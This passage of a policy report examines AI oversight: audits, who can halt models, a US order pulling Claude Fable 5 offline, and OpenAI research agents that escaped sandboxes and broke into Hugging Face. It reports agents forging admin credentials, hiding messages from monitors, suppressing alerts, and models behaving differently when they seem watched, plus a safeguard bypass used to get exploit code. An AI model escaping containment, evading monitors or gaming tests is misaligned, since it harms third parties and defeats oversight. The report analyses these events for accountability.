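These criticisms conflict, since evaluators cannot question staff closely and also keep their distance. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would letting a second organisation review their conclusions, but neither would do much about the small number of evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which six people cannot do.

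### Audits required by law

A legal duty to accept audits would stop a developer from ending them when they became uncomfortable, but few such duties exist. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Using a verifier under the state's SB 813 is also optional.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. The second exception may be needed for now because few organisations can do the work, but it also rewards developers whose terms deter evaluators.

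An audit duty under Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2028. Under laws like this, developers can't refuse an audit, but the laws' value also depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor has to check. If a developer can choose among competing firms, each firm has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework will not assess whether the framework's limits make sense.

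### Models that behave differently under test

Even an evaluator with complete access could reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently during a test. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models adapt to whoever they appear to be talking to. As Krywko explains, its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models reasoned longer and answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company.

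If embedded evaluators use company accounts and hardware, a model may take them for employees and be more careful than it would be with an ordinary customer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do so visibly, which makes the effect harder to detect.

Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they have no reason to think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have occurred, while tests are meant to anticipate them. Each is right about the weakness of the other's method, which is a good reason to use both.

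The November agreements include some evidence that doesn't come from staged tests. Apollo will examine whether models tried to undermine their developers during ordinary use inside OpenAI, and METR will study records from a real training run. But evaluators searching such records can find only what the company's monitoring captured, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to try.

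## Stopping a training run or a release

An evaluator can establish that a model is dangerous without having the power to do anything about it. Stop authority is the power to order, rather than just advise, a halt to a training run, a release or a running system. Inside a company, the chief executive normally has this power and can delegate it to other managers. It is harder to say who can order a halt when the chief executive wants to continue.

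### OpenAI's safety committee

At OpenAI, part of that power belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls the business, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them.

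The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have challenged the reorganisation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return for the state's agreement not to object. Suppose managers wanted to release a model that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee thought too dangerous. The dispute could go through four stages:

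1. The committee can demand more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
2. The company's directors decide whether to comply. On safety and security they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
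3. If the directors refuse, the foundation's board can replace them.
4. If the foundation does nothing, the Attorney General can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco for breaking its promises.

The promise about halts mentions releases but not training runs. The committee also oversees safety in "model development", so its approval right may cover training too. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security".

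A bigger weakness is that the second and third stages involve almost the same people. In September 2026, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. If the foundation removed the company's directors for defying the committee, most of the foundation's board members would lose their own seats on the company's board. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the foundation's board. With about a month left, OpenAI had not named the second.

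Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so they may have been short waits for a missing test.

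Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description of the foundation is odd because the foundation can veto a release.

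Even so, the arrangement is stronger than the one OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because of these safety powers, although the group still thought it contrary to the charity's mission. However, the committee's authority is less well protected than the location of the headquarters. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state, but only "advance notice", with no minimum period, before a material change to the committee's authority.

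### Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors but has no direct say over individual models. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace enough of them with people who would. This may work in a long disagreement about the company's direction, but it is too slow for a model due out next week.

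A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. It presented this provision as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, which is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes. But trustees considering a very expensive halt would know that investors might respond by voting to weaken them. OpenAI's investors cannot do the same to the foundation, because only the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares.

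Alphabet and Meta have no comparable outside body. Founders dominate the shareholder votes at both companies, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta. Its directors could order him to stop a training run, but he could then replace them, so in practice a halt needs his agreement. He can also order a halt more easily than any other chief executive in the industry, because no investor can remove him for it.

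### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, requires directors to act with care and to put the company's interests before their own. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, even one to release a risky product. Directors are more likely to be held liable if they ignore clear warnings about a serious risk or make no real attempt to monitor it.

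After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware court let the case proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Because the shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, the money went to the company, and the victims' families had to bring separate claims.

In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In an unlisted company, they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them, a stake worth about $10 billion at OpenAI when it reorganised. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A hospital that suffered an AI-assisted attack could sue for damages, but could not sue to make the directors weigh its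 interests properly.

A charity has no shareholders, so attorneys general enforce the duties of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. California's attorney general is also entitled to meet the company's senior managers every quarter and members of one of the foundation's committees twice a year. These meetings give an elected official a way to question OpenAI about a dangerous release. No charity controls Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, so no attorney general supervises them in this way.

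### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have defied their chief executive once, on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full legal authority to do so. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

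After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The common description of this as a safety-minded board losing to commercial interests is only partly right. Courthouse News reports that Helen Toner, another director, later said in a deposition that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety. But a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors never tried to halt a model, but employees and an investor with no formal power over the board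 reversed its decision within a week, and they could try to do the same to an order to stop a training run or a release.

Since then, the Safety and Security Committee has gained the power to hold back a single model without dismissing anyone, which would be much easier to justify to employees. Directors also have a written duty to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. But Altman is back on the board, and investors and employees now have far more money at stake. The promises to California also don't stop staff from threatening to leave again.

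### Who ordered the halts of 2026

Developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, mostly after AI agents escaped from test environments. The table shows who made each decision, as far as anyone has disclosed it.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Not disclosed |
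| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when the news broke | Not disclosed |

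The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Management probably ordered all of OpenAI's halts, since the company's Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates. The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved, but nothing public shows that it was. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier failures that led to the break-in. Employees could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, when they linked suspicious activity to it, but they advised that stopping "was not required".

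OpenAI ended its September pause based on its own tests. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The company then patched the software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting them.

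These were sensible checks to make before restarting, but OpenAI also decided whether the results were good enough, and it disclosed the restart only on 23 October, three weeks later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had reported weaknesses from a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

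Management can halt a training run or release very quickly because it doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company. It can also lift the halt whenever it chooses.

### What Brussels and London can order

The European Commission can stop a model against its developer's will. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not carry them out.

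The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This lets a company fix a fault without losing its European customers and gives the Commission a written record to defend in court. The article sets no deadline for this process. It is likely to take weeks or months, which is much longer than a criminal would need to attack hospitals after working out how to use a model against them.

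Article 93 covers models on the European market, so it would probably not allow the Commission to halt a training run in California. The Commission has not announced any use of the power.

Britain has no equivalent. If a developer refused to hold back a dangerous model, ministers would have to ask Parliament for a new power or find one in a law written for another purpose. The American government did the latter in June 2026.

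### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, nobody outside the company could use either model.

The US Commerce Department's order caused the shutdown, but Anthropic cut off more users than the order required. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut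 off everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Lutnick also confirmed the change on X.

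Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a discovery by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reportedly took this to the White House. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, then wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that the government could lift the controls.

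Lutnick's letter did not mention any of this. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use export law against the mere use of a model.

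The legal basis was doubtful. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the main objections are these:

- Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. He did not identify any military-intelligence use.
- He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but that law does not establish that using a model counts as an export.
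- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the department has said before that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Lawfare was more sympathetic to the government and said the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a judge may never settle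 the question.

The order was also better suited to export law than to the danger. If anyone could get past the safeguards, an American criminal was as much of a threat as a foreign one, yet the American would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

The danger may have been small. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but others could check it because many of the models were publicly available. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

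Few officials seem to have had a say before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of review helps explain the speed of the decision, and it means nobody outside the department had to agree that the threat justified the remedy.

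The dispute ended with Anthropic promising to give officials earlier access to future models that could matter for national security and to assign engineers to work with them during tests. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it was not all a result of the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a rival's product offline in an evening.

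### What multi-stakeholder bodies can do

Multi-stakeholder bodies cannot order any of the large developers to stop, but they can write rules for when a developer should stop itself. The group that drafted the EU's Code of Practice included a rule that signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks, and may have to hold back or withdraw the model.

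*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It proposes a supervisor inside each developer with a short, published list of things it could halt: a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside an isolated environment. Developers would pay for the supervisors through a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

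A developer could grant these powers by contract, without any change in the law. The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with each other. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its members and could suspend or expel them. But a bank depended on the clearing house to do business with other banks, whereas a developer expelled from a safety body could still train and sell its models. The authors accept that the arrangement would eventually need a law to last.

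### Is an untested power only a claim?

Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the authority to stop a model "a claim, not a fact" unless whoever claims it names the person who decides, gives the date the arrangement took effect and publishes a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. That person or body should also show that someone has used the power or tested it with independent observers, or admit that nobody has.

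| Who can order a halt | On what trigger | How fast | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its own judgement of safety | Depends on when managers brief it | Two formal delays, details not public |
| Anthropic's trust, by replacing directors | None specified | Slowly | None |
| Management at any developer | Its own judgement or its safety framework | Within hours | Several times in 2026 |
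| European Commission | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Probably weeks or months | None |
| US Commerce Department, through export law | A national security concern it need not explain | In less than 90 minutes | Once, for 18 days |
| British government | No statutory power | Depends on the developer's agreement | None |
| Multi-stakeholder bodies | No power to halt | Not applicable | None |

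The power to stop a model can affect a developer even if no one uses it. A developer that fears an order from the Commission may fix a model early, and the Commission then never issues the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that a supervisor's warnings work only if the company believes stronger measures could follow. They also give more weight to decisions that change after a challenge than to the number of stops. By that measure, Kolter's informal requests for data may matter more than his two formal ones, and the Commission could have some effect before it withdraws a model. But outsiders can only credit the Commission with that effect if someone publishes the decisions it changed.

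Using a power does not show that its holder will use it well. The Commerce Department has more clearly used its power than the Commission has, but it forced a model offline in an evening over a technique that may have added little to what criminals could already do with other models.

The standard also needs to distinguish halts that management accepts from halts it opposes. All the pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 appear to have been management's own decisions, and Kolter testified that nobody had resisted the committee's delays. No developer's board or safety committee is yet publicly known to have halted a model against determined opposition from management. The closest case is Altman's dismissal, which lasted five days.

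The Safety and Security Committee could test part of this with a drill, ordering a halt to a real training run without warning the staff while METR timed how long it took. That would show whether the order reached the right people and the machines stopped, but not whether directors would hold back a model worth billions of dollars while a rival released its own. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

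## Investigating incidents and imposing consequences

OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI stopped the tests that led to the attack a week after the attack ended. Stopping them then could only prevent further harm, so someone still had to investigate, tell those affected, and decide whether OpenAI should pay for the harm or change how it worked. OpenAI's staff, outside researchers and several public agencies have each done part of this.

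### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, and broke in.

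OpenAI gives the fullest account of the damage in its technical report. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a company OpenAI has not named and an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm. OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

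Hugging Face did its own reconstruction of the incident and recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content it found they had opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Even so, a company whose code and passwords have been copied has to do much the same repair work whatever the intruder intended.

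### The Australian health portal

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California cites this episode in its lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI's models opened non-public data on Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

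How serious this was depends on what the files contained. A statistics portal may hold only totals, which would reveal little about individual patients. But the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", a description that no court has tested.

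The dates are also much less precise than those for Hugging Face:

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission | June, when the agent got in |
| OpenAI recognises its role | 20 July | After the Hugging Face attack, according to the complaint |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | By October, if OpenAI's general statement that it had notified affected organisations covers the portal |
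| Notice to a government | No date in OpenAI's account of its initial response | The victim was a government |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 16 November at the latest, when California sued |

If the complaint is right, nobody recognised the Australian break-in until after the Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July. That is a delay of at least 13 days, even if the agent got in as late as 30 June.

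### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service meant only to supply software. On 26 May some of them used the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. The same day, agents in unrelated work used login tokens that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

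Staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the agents kept control of the shared service for another week. The service crashed under the load on 4 July. The next day, staff found that the agents had gained administrator rights, and took the service offline. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

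On 20 July, OpenAI recognised its part in the attack. That was 55 days after a team first saw agents on the internet, 23 days after the June alert, and nine days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also needed help from the victim, Hugging Face, to discover its own role in the attack. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to a set of stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion four days earlier.

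Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Most of the delay arose because OpenAI had not connected what different employees had seen. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know how the agents were using their message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own findings show it missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

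### When the reporting clock starts

California's SB 53, which was already in force, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, a company should submit a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

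| Rule | Deadline, counted from 20 July | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 4 August | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 23 July | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 25 July | Yes, for companies that had signed it |

OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July came before all three dates, but it was a blog post, not a report to an agency. None of these deadlines would have made much difference, because each is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring discovers its incidents late, so it can meet the deadline and still leave a victim uninformed for weeks.

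The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly solved this. Its 72-hour reporting period could also start once a developer learned enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If the discoveries of 5 July had met that standard, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official could not have stopped the tests, but might have asked why they had restarted.

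Also, SB 53 probably did not require a report. The law covers four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, one from a loss of control and the other from someone gaining access to a model's weights. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. The Hugging Face attack was probably none of these.

The remaining category covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that agents that forged administrator credentials and hid messages in folder names meet this definition. OpenAI could answer that the agents were looking for ways to complete a task, not trying to deceive anyone. The Australian break-in is also hard to classify, because reading files injures nobody.

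The European position is no clearer, since the AI Act's exclusion for research may cover a model that never went on the market.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but other developers could wait months for lessons they need immediately.

### Two reports on the same day

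On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside inquiry. The two documents are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's investigators had access to the company's records and staff, and help from the security firm CrowdStrike, so they could trace the agents' actions almost hour by hour. The report includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision to let the June test continue, and an admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of alignment incidents to a separate review. It says little about why on-call staff thought it was safe to continue, or what pressure they were under.

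Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who conducted the outside inquiry, say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions.

The outside experts concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents were looking for the solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter an agent that was trying to find out how it would be scored. This shows what outside experts can add to facts the company already has.

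However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, though Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May and the week OpenAI took to recognise its role after the attack. The inquiry also focused on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so it could better explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack than why the company's managers failed to notice.

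METR has since described what a full investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, with shorter inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. A six-day inquiry fits the shorter kind.

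A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes in the United States. The board, which has no equivalent for AI, can compel evidence but also relies on engineers from the airlines and manufacturers involved. It cannot fine anyone, and nobody can use its official conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hold back.

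The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also issued a brief on these problems in September. The General Assembly created the panel to assess existing research, and its members are experts serving in a personal capacity. The panel is arguably multi-stakeholder, since governments appoint its members and researchers write its findings, but it has no power to demand a company's records. Australia examined these problems in a Rapid Review, which ended with 18 recommendations.

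### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve everything related to the attack. They based their concerns on "facts already in the public record", which suggests that they had learned about the incident much as the public did. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, which his office announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

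Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the start of October. The quarterly meetings OpenAI had promised California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, evidently did not give him the documents he wanted.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time California sued, according to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of them.

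Most of the 80 losses of control may have been minor incidents rather than attacks on other companies, since an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website might count as one. Outsiders cannot tell how serious they were, which is one of Bonta's complaints. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

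OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow, the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings without handing over the records an investigator needs to check them.

The threat of punishment may make companies less open. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less. A reporting duty that clearly defines an incident would reduce this problem, because a company would no longer be volunteering evidence that its rivals could withhold.

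### What changed inside OpenAI

Only OpenAI could contain the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 internal repositories the agents had used for messages. The staff then blocked the hacking test and disconnected the research environment from the internet. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

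OpenAI's longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company promised more isolated test environments, wider monitoring of the agents' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. It also paused some training and later signed agreements with outside evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also pledged to invest significantly more in intervening quickly when agents misbehave.

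An escape on 20 September gave an early indication of how well this was working. California alleges that an agent got out of its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing escapes since July but was still slow to respond to them. An agent can do a lot in two hours. In July, the agents went from a single Hugging Face worker to control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

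### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to restrain the company.

The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on a law written for AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

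The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's timeline partly supports this, since agents had reached the internet and used Hugging Face users' tokens in May. But the report combines what staff knew then with what investigators reconstructed later. A warning that looks obvious in an August report might have been one of many alerts in June. The state's strongest evidence is the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service.

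CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The fact that other developers have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took enough care. It is a better argument against relying on lawsuits, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic.

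California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations each against the company and the foundation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

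The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead of escapes. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from the number of deceptive communications the company had sent about a medical device. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that such an order is one possible benefit of the case. The other is discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery could establish who knew about the agents' escapes in May and June, and why the tests continued. A settlement could end the case before the public learned any of this.

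No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

### Fines and inquiries elsewhere

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating several developers. Its inquiry partly addresses OpenAI's objection, because it could show whether other companies had similar failures. But Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The commission can require companies to hand over documents, but usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

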